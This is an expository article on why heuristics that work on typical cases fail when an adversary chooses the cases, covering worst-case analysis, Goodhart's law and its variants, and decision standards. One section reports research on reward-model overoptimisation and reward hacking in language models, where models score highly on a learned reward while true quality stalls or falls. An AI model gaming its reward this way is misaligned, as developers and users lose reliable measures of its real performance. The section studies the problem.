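# How fixed rules that work on typical cases fail when an adversary chooses the cases

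## Fixed rules, typical cases and chosen cases

A heuristic, or fixed rule, is a procedure for making decisions or computing answers. Its user settles on it before seeing the cases, and it isn't guaranteed to be right on all of them. A case is one situation to which the user applies the rule, such as an email for a spam filter, an application for a lending rule, or a list of numbers for a sorting program. People rely on heuristics because they take little effort to use and do well on the cases that usually come up. They can do far worse when someone else influences which cases come up. For example, a spammer who has worked out what a filter checks for writes messages that get past it, so the filter's accuracy on last year's mail is a poor guide to its accuracy on this year's.

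An adversary here is any agent, malicious or not, that can influence which cases arise and that either gains when the rule does badly or has different aims from the user. Adversarial selection occurs when an adversary uses what it knows about the rule to choose or construct cases. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treat the errors that attackers induce in machine-learning systems as one instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its usefulness once people optimise for it. They add that attackers can also fool hand-written programs and human judges, so the problem is not specific to machine learning.

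### Average-case and worst-case loss

Write *f* for the rule, *x* for a case and *L(f, x)* for the loss that the user suffers when *f* meets *x*. Let *D* be a probability distribution over ordinary cases, which describes how often each sort turns up when nobody is steering. Then:

- average-case loss = the expectation of *L(f, x)* when *x* comes from *D*
- worst-case loss = the maximum of *L(f, x)* over every *x* that could arise

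*D* appears only in the average, so every average-case figure depends on an assumed distribution. *Distributional Analysis* (2020), a textbook chapter on the average-case study of algorithms, recommends average-case analysis when recent and representative data make the distribution well understood. Worst-case analysis needs no such data. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) describes the worst case, for running times, as what happens under "the most adversarial choice among all possible inputs".

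A small average loss does little to limit the maximum loss. Suppose losses are never negative and average 1 under *D*. A loss of 1,000 can then occur in at most one case in a thousand, because anything more frequent would push the average above 1 by itself, and a loss of a million can occur in at most one case in a million. The average therefore limits how often large losses occur under *D*, but not how large they can be. Cases with probability zero under *D* do not affect the average, however bad they are.

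The simplex method shows how wide the gap can be. It is an algorithm from the 1940s for optimising a linear function subject to linear constraints, and it routinely solves problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Practitioners went on using it, sensibly enough, because nobody was sending them Klee and Minty's problems. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, observes that worst-case analysis amounts to a "Murphy's Law" model of data, in which an adversary picks the input as a function of the algorithm, and he calls this model rather paranoid outside security applications. Whether it is paranoid in a given setting depends on whether anyone there has both a reason to pick bad inputs and the means to do it. (Which of the two standards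 a user ought to adopt is a further matter, which belongs to decision theory.)

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a rule errs on 1% of ordinary cases, and its user earns 2 on each case it gets right and loses 100 on each error. The average profit per case is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98. A lender is in roughly this position, earning a little interest on each good loan and losing the principal on each bad one.

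Now let an adversary supply a share *q* of the cases, every one of them an error. The average profit becomes

(1 − *q*) × 0.98 − 100*q*,

which reaches zero at *q* = 0.98 / 100.98, or about 0.97%. Fewer than one case in a hundred is enough to wipe out the profit. If the adversary's share rises to 5%, the user loses about 4.07 per case.

At the break-even point the rule still gets about 98% of all cases right, down from 99%, and a user who watches only the success rate might take the drop for noise. Yet the rule's average benefit has fallen to zero. Frequency of failure and average performance are different measures. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) makes a similar distinction, concentrating on how many inputs heuristics fail on and leaving the formal theory of average-case hardness to other work.

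Much of the fragility comes from errors losing far more than correct decisions earn. If an error lost 10 instead of 100, the ordinary profit would be 1.88 per case, and the adversary would need to supply nearly 16% of the cases to cancel it. The original calculation also assumes that every case the adversary sends causes an error. If only half of them do, the share needed doubles to about 1.96%. An adversary who knows nothing about the rule and sends cases drawn from *D* does no harm at any share, because the average profit on those cases is also 0.98.

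### What the adversary knows and can do

An adversary who chooses the cases may make a fixed rule fail every time, do no harm, or do something in between. The harm depends on four things: what the adversary knows about the rule, whether it acts after the user has fixed the rule, which cases it can produce and how easily, and whether the user can revise the rule. Security researchers classify attackers in similar ways. The US standards agency NIST (2025), for example, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

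Attackers differ in how much they know about a system. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish the "whitebox" attacker, who has the system's full internals and the data behind it, from the "blackbox" attacker, who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Even blackbox access helps an attacker considerably. In the example above, an adversary who can privately try ordinary cases against the rule and recognise errors will find one in every hundred tries on average, and can then submit only the errors.

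The order of moves matters because it determines whether the cases can depend on the rule. If the adversary commits first, the user can study the adversary's behavior and fit the rule to it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model is another distribution of inputs, from which the defender can collect samples. In research on image classifiers, they note, several groups had built detectors that identified manipulated images by their statistical peculiarities. The detectors worked as long as the attack stayed the same, but Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them with attacks designed to evade detection.

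When cases arrive one after another, adversaries also differ in whether they see the rule's earlier answers before picking the next case. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994) gave the standard definitions in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*. Despite its name, an oblivious adversary knows the rule, but it fixes the whole sequence of cases before seeing any of the rule's answers. An adaptive adversary chooses each case after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. The two are equally strong against a deterministic rule, because its answers depend only on the cases it has received, so anyone with a description of the rule can work them all out in advance.

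An adaptive adversary becomes more powerful than an oblivious one once the rule involves chance. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) gives the example of a computer with two pages of data and a cache, a fast memory that holds one of them. A request for the other page is a miss, and after each miss the program decides at random which page to keep. An adaptive adversary sees which page the cache holds and asks for the other, so every request is a miss. An oblivious adversary has to guess which page the cache holds, so its chance of causing *n* misses in *n* requests is 1/2ⁿ, which is under one in a thousand for ten requests.

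The range of cases open to an adversary depends on whether it chooses, alters or constructs them. Choosing means picking from cases that already exist, like a shopper who buys only the items that a shop's pricing rule has underpriced. A low error rate gives some protection against this, because the adversary has to find the errors. If the rule in the example erred on one ordinary case in 10,000 instead of one in a hundred, the search would take a hundred times as many tries.

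Altering means starting from a given case and changing it. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past a copyright detector, but the result must still show that match, or viewers will leave. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) includes this kind of limit in a model of spam filtering. Each change to a message has a cost. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if the gain from fooling the filter exceeds their total cost. A message is therefore not worth disguising if the filter rates it as spam by a wide enough margin. The spammer also avoids changes that would make the message useless for selling anything.

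An adversary who constructs cases doesn't have to preserve an original, though the case may still need to carry a payload, such as malware that runs, or look innocent to a human observer. A spammer who wants one particular message delivered is altering a case, while one who will accept any message that sells the product is constructing one and has more options. A low error rate under *D* is weak protection against either kind of adversary, because they may produce cases that rarely occur under *D*.

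Bad cases can also exist but be too hard to find. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) imagined a schoolteacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with problems he cannot solve. Grouse has to be able to show the class an answer, so he needs problems whose solutions are easy to check. In Heuristica, one of the possible worlds Impagliazzo describes, some of these problems are intractable, but finding them is also intractable. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that would take Gauss more than a day to solve, and a year to find one that would take him more than a month. A heuristic would be fairly safe from an adversary in such a world, because the adversary would have to work harder to do more damage.

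The real world does not seem to be like that. Cryptography depends on people being able to quickly and routinely generate problems that are hard for everyone else. The blog post *rethinking hueristica* (2024) points out that software now solves many problems whose solutions are easy to check, yet cryptography remains secure. It concludes that success on real-world problems differs from success on average in Impagliazzo's sense. His sense covers every distribution from which someone could efficiently draw cases, including the ones used in cryptography. A heuristic can therefore work very well on problems from industry even though an adversary can easily generate problems that defeat it.

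A user who can revise the rule can limit how long an adversary exploits each weakness. In the example, when the adversary supplies 5% of cases, the user loses about 4,070 over a thousand cases and needs more than 4,000 clean cases to recover it. Repairing the rule after a hundred cases would cut the loss to a tenth. A user who cannot revise the rule has to rely on what Gilmer and colleagues, following earlier security research, call proactive defences, which must anticipate attacks, rather than reactive ones, which adapt to attacks already under way.

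### Selection and ordinary change

Reed warblers set their feeding rate by combining the sight of their chicks' open mouths with the sound of their calls, according to *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999). This rule works well when the nest holds their own young. A common cuckoo chick throws out the host's eggs or young and grows up alone, so it shows only one open mouth, but it compensates by calling faster. A single warbler chick calls about once every three seconds, and a whole brood calls between three and four times a second. The lone cuckoo calls more than five times a second, and the warblers feed it at about the rate they would feed a brood of four. They feed a blackbird chick of similar size in the same nest much less, unless an experimenter plays cuckoo calls beside it.

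Cuckoos don't understand the rules they exploit. Natural selection favoured chicks whose calls worked on their hosts, so the calls may be specific to those hosts. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played cuckoo calls beside the nests of barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use. Male parents brought food less often than they did with no recording, and females did the same for one of the two kinds of cuckoo call. The swallows' own chicks were in the nest throughout, so the experiment didn't test how swallows would respond to a cuckoo raised alone, but it counts against the idea that the calls work on any parent bird. Hosts' rules can also change over generations. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* describes an arms race in which hosts evolve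 to reject foreign eggs or chicks and parasites evolve ways to get round this.

*The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes aquatic insects that are drawn to surfaces that reflect polarised light, which for most of their history meant water. Roads and buildings can reflect it more strongly than streams do, so the insects lay their eggs there and the eggs die. The failure is as complete as the warblers', but road-builders gain nothing from it and would have put the roads in the same places whatever rule the insects followed. This is ordinary distribution shift, in which the cases change without anyone searching for ones that make the rule fail.

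In the notation used earlier, a shift replaces *D* with another distribution *D′*, which may be much worse for the rule but is the same whichever *f* the user has chosen. Under adversarial selection, the distribution depends on *f*, so changing *f* changes the cases. The size of the damage does not distinguish the two, since a shift that raised the error rate in the break-even example from 1% to 3% would turn the profit of 0.98 into a loss of 1.06 without any adversary.

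When cases shift for reasons unrelated to the rule, a user can collect fresh cases, refit the rule and expect the improvement to last until the world changes again. Dalvi and colleagues explain that this fails against an adversary because methods for drifting data let the source of the data change over time, but do not let that change depend on the classifier itself. For example, early spam filters did well until spammers began to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. When designers modified the filters to catch those tricks, the spammers switched to new ones.

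## How selection separates a proxy from its goal

Most rules act on a proxy, something measurable that tends to go with what the user wants. A spam filter, for example, uses the words in a message because it can't observe whether the reader would want the message. When someone picks cases for their high proxy values, the link between proxy and goal can weaken, even without an adversary.

This is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, he wrote that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to the law.

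Goodhart was thinking of the demand for money. Around 1970 the Bank's economists estimated how much money the British public would hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. If it was, the Bank could control the growth of money through interest rates alone and drop its direct limits on bank lending. The authorities adopted this approach in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the Sydney paper, calls the experience that followed troublesome and at times unhappy. In 1972 and 1973 the broad measure of money grew far faster than the estimates implied. Banks, now free to compete, had begun to offer much better rates on large deposits, and some borrowers took out loans just to redeposit the money. A narrower measure kept to its old relationship for the time being. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the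 relationship that broke down was nearly always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its guide.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. For a state of the world *s*, *G(s)* is the value of the goal and *M(s)* is the value of the proxy. The paper calls whoever uses the proxy a "regulator". The regulator can't act on *G* directly, so it accepts only states in which *M(s)* is at least some threshold *c*.

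The regressional mechanism affects any proxy that measures its goal imperfectly. In the model, *M* equals *G* plus normally distributed noise. States with a high *M* tend to have both a high *G* and large positive noise, so their *G* is predictably lower than their *M*. A coach who picks basketball players by height will get better players than one who picks at random, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best.

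In the extremal mechanism, selection favors cases in a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The user may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line to a slight curve, whose missing terms are small over the observed range but large outside it. Or the relationship itself may change at some value *a*, so that *G* = *M* + *x* when *M* is at most *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* when *M* is above *a*. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. Damage predictions based on its readings will be most wrong for the worst storms.

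The causal mechanism arises when the regulator changes the world instead of choosing among existing states. A teacher who alters the marks in the register raises *M* without changing *G*. Acting on a common cause of the proxy and the goal can also weaken their relationship. Suppose scores on two tests are correlated partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that source of correlation shrinks, and each score becomes a weaker predictor of the other. This can happen even when the regulator understands the relationship correctly, because its own action changes the relationship. For example, a wind model may be accurate until someone uses it to site many windmills, which slow the wind.

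The adversarial mechanism involves another agent with different aims. Suppose people use sweetness as a sign that food is nutritious, which works fairly well for fruit. Someone who wants their fruit can invent candy and offer to swap. The candy is sweeter than any fruit but has almost no nutrients, so people who judge by sweetness accept the trade and end up worse fed. Because fruit is limited, the candy maker's aims conflict with their goal, nutrition, but not with their proxy, sweetness. If a fruit of pure sugar grew wild, people who searched hard enough for sweetness would find it on their own, and the failure would be extremal rather than adversarial.

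Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial kind by whether the regulator has given the other agent an incentive. They call it adversarial misalignment when the regulator hasn't. Their main case of this is named after Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that using a social indicator to make decisions invites people to corrupt it. The regulator selects on *M*ᴿ = *G*ᴿ + *X*, where *X* is the proxy's error. The agent knows this and selects beforehand on *M*ᴬ = *G*ᴬ × *X*, where *G*ᴬ is its own goal.

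A small case shows why an agent would multiply its goal, *G*ᴬ, by the error in the regulator's metric, *X*. Suppose each is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the agent removes every state where their product is −1. In the states that remain, either both are +1 or both are −1. The agent has gained nothing yet, because *G*ᴬ is still +1 only half the time. But when the regulator selects for a high *M*ᴿ, it favours states where *X* is +1. *G*ᴬ is also +1 in all of those states, so the regulator unknowingly selects for the agent's goal.

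Where the regulator does offer an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The payment adds *M*ᴿ to the agent's own goal, and the agent then raises *M*ᴿ in a way the regulator hadn't considered, such as breeding cobras. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects. For example, a school paid according to its exam results might admit the applicants who test best, which raises its results without improving its teaching.

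### The best of a thousand candidates

To calculate the size of the regressional effect, suppose that *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *ξ* (xi) is the error in the proxy. Suppose also that *G* and *ξ* are independent normal variables, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the user picks the candidate with the highest *M* out of 1,000.

*M* has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average, so the winner's *M* is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. *G* and *ξ* contribute equally to the variation in *M*, and on average they contribute equally to the winning score, about 2.3 each. More generally, when both average zero,

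expected *G*, given that *M* = *m*, is *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*)).

A user who takes the score at face value therefore expects twice what they get. They also miss the best candidate, whose *G* would be about 3.24. The choice is still good, because a *G* of 2.3 is better than roughly 99% of candidates and the chance that the winner is below average is 1 in 1,001. Searching a million candidates raises the winner's *M* to about 6.9 and its *G* to about 3.4.

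Decision analysts call the overestimate the optimizer's curse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains it using auctions, where the winner probably overestimated what the item was worth. It also gives an example where the damage is much worse. Five actions are each worth $10, and the user's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are each worth −$20, and the estimates of those have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten belongs to one of the −$20 actions about nine times in ten. A user who always takes the action with the highest estimate therefore averages about −$17, compared with −$5 for picking at random.

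The errors in this example are normal, as they were among the thousand candidates, but they are not independent of the goal, because the worst actions have the largest errors. A user who knew how noisy each estimate was could correct for the noise by pulling noisier estimates further towards a prior expectation. Arbital objects that this works only if the prior and the noise levels are right, and that a wide enough search will find the places where they are wrong.

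### When stronger selection does harm

Independent errors can cause a different problem if a few of them are very large, because the candidate with the highest *M* may then be no better than a random pick. Suppose *G* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a thousand candidates, and *M* equals *G* exactly, except that one candidate, picked at random, has an error of +2. The correlation between *M* and *G* is still about 0.98, and the ten candidates with the highest *M* have an average *G* of about 0.95. But the single candidate with the highest *M* is always the one with the error, and its *G* averages 0.5, the average for all thousand candidates.

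El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how this depends on the tail of *ξ*, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A normal error is about fifty billion times less likely to exceed eight standard deviations than four. For an error with a power-law tail, doubling the level divides the chance of exceeding it by a fixed number, which might be only five or six. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extended the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. The table below combines both sets of results.

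| Goal *G* | Error *ξ* | Expected *G* as selection on *M* gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of *G* | Keeps rising |
| Normal | Normal, correlated with *G* but with a smaller variance | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent of *G* | Rises, then levels off below 1 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent of *G* | Rises, then falls back towards the unselected average |
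| Never above 0, with no lower limit | Power law, with a thicker tail where *G* is worse | Eventually falls without limit |
| Exponential, never below 0 | Power law, with large errors only where *G* is small | Falls towards 0 |

With normal variables, a very high *M* most likely comes from a fairly high *G* and a fairly high *ξ* together, because either one alone would have to be extraordinarily large. With a power-law error and a bounded goal, it most likely comes from one huge error, and *G* contributes little. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between *M* and *G* among the top candidates can then turn negative. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds a high bar tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the bar. Candidates with a low *G* need a larger error to qualify, so those that qualify tend to overshoot by more, and the highest scores tend to go to those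 with the lowest *G*.

As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal shouldn't be used to select fewer than the top 49% of candidates. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

They call the law "weak" when further selection stops helping and "strong" when it makes the goal worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, and add "benign" for cases where the proxy loses its correlation with the goal but the goal still rises to its maximum. The two normal cases are benign. In both, the expected *G* is a fixed multiple of *M*, and the multiple is positive whenever the proxy and the goal were positively correlated initially. A proxy that looks useful on ordinary candidates therefore stays useful however strictly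 the user selects.

Dependence matters much more when the tails are heavy. In the fifth row of the table, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of *G*, so a user who checked only those two properties would find nothing wrong. In the last row, lighter tails make the result worse, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. Large errors in this construction occur only with small values of *G*, and the lighter the tail, the smaller *G* must be for an error of a given size. For large *m*, the expected value of *G* among candidates with *M* above *m* is about 1/*m*ᵇ⁻¹ (taking the smallest possible error to be 1), where a larger *b* means a lighter tail. At *m* = 10 this gives about 0.01 for *b* = 3 and 0.001 for *b* = 4, compared with an average of 1 before selection.

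El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designer underestimates how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, achieved a real satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They call the simulation suggestive but not compelling evidence about real systems.

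The mathematician Terence Tao has described the same problem in terms of functions. The location of a function's maximum can be very unstable, so two functions that agree closely on typical inputs may have their maxima in quite different places. For example, the function e^(−*x*²) peaks at *x* = 0 and falls towards zero on either side. Near *x* = 0 it is very close to 1 − *x*² + *x*⁴/2. At *x* = 0.5 the two are 0.779 and 0.781, and maximising the approximation between −0.5 and 0.5 gives the right answer, *x* = 0. Maximising it between −3 and 3 gives *x* = 3 or −3, where the approximation is 32.5 and the true function is about 0.0001. Testing the approximation on typical inputs, here those near zero, would not have revealed this. Tao concluded more generally that a function's average-case behaviour is a dangerous guide to its worst or best case.

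### Measurements on reward models

Developers train language models to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller ones on its choices, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The large model's score, which represented the goal, rose at first and later fell. When they picked whichever of *n* answers a smaller model scored highest, the large model's score followed the curve *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* measures how far selection had shifted the answers from the original distribution and *α* and *β* are constants for a given reward model. This curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*).

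Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, since independent normal noise would have let the score keep rising. They did not expect their results to cover the adversarial mechanism, because their GPT-3 series models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

Later work has found overoptimisation under other training methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but by less each time. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes models whose scores from a reward model became near-perfect while their accuracy stagnated. The evidence on model size is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. It also cites work in which more capable agents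 often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

How much selection a proxy can stand also depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, when the true rewards are independent normal draws, the gain over the starting policy is at most

*σ* √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pN*)}).

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the true reward, *K* is a cap on how far training may shift the answers, *N* is the number of human comparisons used to build the reward model, and *p* is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given question. Once *K* passes the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, and only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 40% if every answer is relevant. Aouad and colleagues found that a law of this form fitted their experiments closely. They compare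 the process to choosing among draws from a normal distribution using noisy comparisons, which is nearly the thousand-candidate problem.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent does worse by maximising a proxy than by acting without any information about the goal, unless the proxy's specification carries an astronomical amount of information about the goal. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a proxy built from little information can lead to an improvement. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on it. They think serious harm is plausibly the default because the proxy's error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder outcome. This is a judgement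 about real errors, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring distribution tails in real applications as future work.

### When an adversary sets the error

Nobody chooses *ξ* in the models of the last two sections, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say explicitly that they left out malicious players. Suppose a malicious player adds a candidate with a *G* of −3 to the earlier thousand with independent normal errors, where the best *M* is about 4.6. The player can choose this candidate's *ξ*, loses *k* for each unit of *ξ*, and gains *b* if the user picks the candidate.

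The owner needs an *ξ* slightly above 7.6 and will produce it whenever *b* is more than 7.6*k*. The user then gets −3, compared with 2.3 under the old procedure and 0 from a random choice. A standard normal error of that size would occur by chance in about one in 70 trillion candidates. The tail of the error distribution determined the outcome in the previous cases, but it no longer offers any protection, and the outcome now depends on how much it costs to produce an error.

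Searching harder doesn't help much either. If the user looks at a million honest candidates instead of a thousand, the bar rises from 4.6 to 6.9, and the owner's cost of cheating rises by only 30%, from 7.6*k* to 9.9*k*.

An adversary also makes the error depend on the goal. An owner whose candidate has a goal value of *g* adds an error of 4.6 − *g*, so the worst candidates get the largest errors and all of them have about the same *M*. Among these candidates, the proxy therefore provides no information about the goal.

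The damage is still limited. A candidate is worth disguising only if *g* is above 4.6 − *b*/*k*, so the user gets nothing worse than about −0.4 if winning is worth 5*k* to the owner, and nothing worse than about −5.4 if it's worth 10*k*. Spammers face the same calculation when a filter rates their message as spam by a wide margin. Candy is a bad case because sugar is cheap. But where raising *G* costs less per unit than raising *ξ*, an owner who only wants to be picked will improve the candidate instead of disguising it. The calculation also assumes the owner knows where the bar is. An owner who doesn't know has to add more error than necessary or risk paying for a disguise that fails.

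### What counts as Goodhart's law

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that one of the four mechanisms, the regressional one, doesn't deserve the name. If taller players are better on average all the way up, then height is as good a measure among the tallest as it was before, and no regularity has collapsed. The post would keep the name for failures that go beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation.

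*Constructing Goodhart*, another forum post, sets a stricter test by requiring that optimising the proxy turn out worse than not optimising at all. It argues that, under a wide range of assumptions, random error alone doesn't meet this test. The argument is sound for errors independent of the goal, whatever their tails. A candidate with a higher *G* needs a smaller *ξ* to pass any given threshold, so it is always at least as likely to be selected as one with a lower *G*. The expected *G* of those selected therefore can't fall below the average of the whole pool. The harm that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found with independent errors is relative to milder selection. Selection can do worse than a random choice only if the error depends on the goal, as it does in Arbital's ten actions or when an adversary sets the error.

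*Constructing Goodhart* instead attributes the failure to trade-offs. Its example is the story of Soviet factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If a factory's moulds had been chosen at random, pushing for more nails might well improve their size too, since the moulds would be as likely to be too big as too small. But managers usually make changes that improve one thing without harming another as soon as they notice them. After that, the factory can make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker. This may be worthwhile at first if the factory was making too few, but continued pressure eventually does more harm than good.

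A commenter on the post gave a geometric example of this. The goal is *x* + *y*, the user can measure only *x*, and the available points satisfy *x*² + *y*² ≤ 2. Inside the circle, raising *x* while *y* stays the same always increases the total. The best point is *x* = *y* = 1, with a total of 2. Maximising *x* leads to *x* = 1.41 and *y* = 0, with a total of 1.41. A user who started at a random point has probably gained, but one who started near the best point has lost, so whether maximising *x* passes the post's test depends on the starting point.

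None of these examples includes an adversary, so if they count as cases of Goodhart's law, the law can apply without one. But the events of the 1970s did involve banks and borrowers who responded to a change of policy, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

People also disagree about how closely adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err, resemble Goodhart's law. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, notes that people who work on aligning AI systems with human aims like to make this comparison, but he thinks it is only an aid to intuition. He argues that in the ordinary Goodhart case, nobody is looking for inputs that the system handles badly. The system picks an input to maximise something, and may happen to pick a bad one. He adds that having many options can make the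 problem easier, since the system can stay with one that people have already rated highly, whereas an attacker might leave it with only two, one of them a trap. A commenter on the Arbital entry argues instead that if a neural network estimates the goal, and an optimiser can freely adjust the network's input to raise the estimate, the optimiser is doing what attackers do when they make adversarial examples.

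An optimiser and an attacker can run the same search, but their different aims change the result. An optimiser selects for a high proxy score, *G* + *ξ*, whether it comes from the goal *G* or the error *ξ*. If the two are independent normal variables with equal variance, on average half of the gain it finds is in *G*. An attacker who gains from a low *G* looks for as much *ξ* as possible, and the user can't count on any of the gain being in *G*. So if a proxy holds up when its own user optimises it, that is only weak evidence that it will hold up against an attacker.

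*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also argues that the "adversarial" category is too broad, and that it is defined in terms of agents while at least the regressional and extremal categories are statistical. It suggests dividing the category by how the incentives go wrong. The incentives may most reward an outcome the designer doesn't want. Or they may most reward the right outcome but be wrong along the way, as with a tax of 10% on incomes up to $50,000 and 15% on the whole of any higher income. Someone who earns $50,001 then takes home about $2,500 less than someone who earns $50,000. In other cases the agent controls the information, as when executives who are paid according to reported earnings inflate the reports.

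Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had acknowledged that the adversarial category was the least clear of the four. In later work he concluded that every failure involving several agents is one that a single agent could also run into, but caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On this view, "adversarial" describes who exploits the proxy, while the other three categories describe how it fails. The candy maker fits this description, since candy exploits the same weakness that a wild fruit of pure sugar would.

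## Average-case and worst-case standards of choice

A rule that does well on average but terribly in the worst case can be a good or a bad choice, depending on the user's standard. Suppose a user must choose between rules A and B, which have the following payoffs.

| | Ordinary case | Rare case | Average if 1% of cases are rare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 10 | −100 | 8.90 | 104 |
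| Rule B | 6 | 4 | 5.98 | 4 |

The payoffs are utilities, which means that they already allow for how much the user minds a large loss.

### Four standards

The average-case standard is expected utility under a prior, the user's probability distribution over cases before seeing which one comes up. A rule's expected utility is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of the case. If rare cases have probability *p*, A has expected utility 10 − 110*p* and B has 6 − 2*p*. A is well ahead at *p* = 1%, the two are equal at *p* = 4/108, or about 3.7%, and B is better above that.

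Maximin ignores *p* and picks the rule whose lowest payoff is highest, which is B. Statisticians usually work with losses instead of payoffs and call the same standard minimax. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered minimax a generally reasonable solution when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

Minimax regret compares each rule with the best the user could have done in the same case. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced this version in a 1951 review of Wald's book. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, gives the formula as

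*L(a, s)* = max *I(a′, s)* − *I(a, s)*,

where *I(a, s)* is the income from act *a* in state *s*, and the maximum is over all available acts *a′*. A has no regret in ordinary cases and a regret of 104 in rare ones. B has a regret of 4 in ordinary cases and none in rare ones, so B again wins. A user who can randomise does slightly better by using A one time in 27, which makes the expected regret 3.85 in both kinds of case.

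Savage thought that applying the worst-case standard to raw income was far too pessimistic, partly because it could make evidence useless. Suppose a free test flags 99.9% of rare cases and never flags an ordinary one. Using B on flagged cases and A on the rest earns 10 in ordinary cases and an average of 3.896 in rare ones. Since 3.896 is below the 4 that B guarantees, a maximin user ignores the test and always uses B, however accurate the test is, unless it is perfect. A user who minimises the largest regret would want the test, because following it cuts that regret from 4 to about 0.1.

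Savage defended minimax regret mainly as a compromise for groups whose members disagree about the probabilities. It minimizes what he called "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion." If one member is certain that the next case is ordinary and another is certain that it is rare, using A one time in 27 gives each of them an expected regret of 3.85, judged by their own beliefs.

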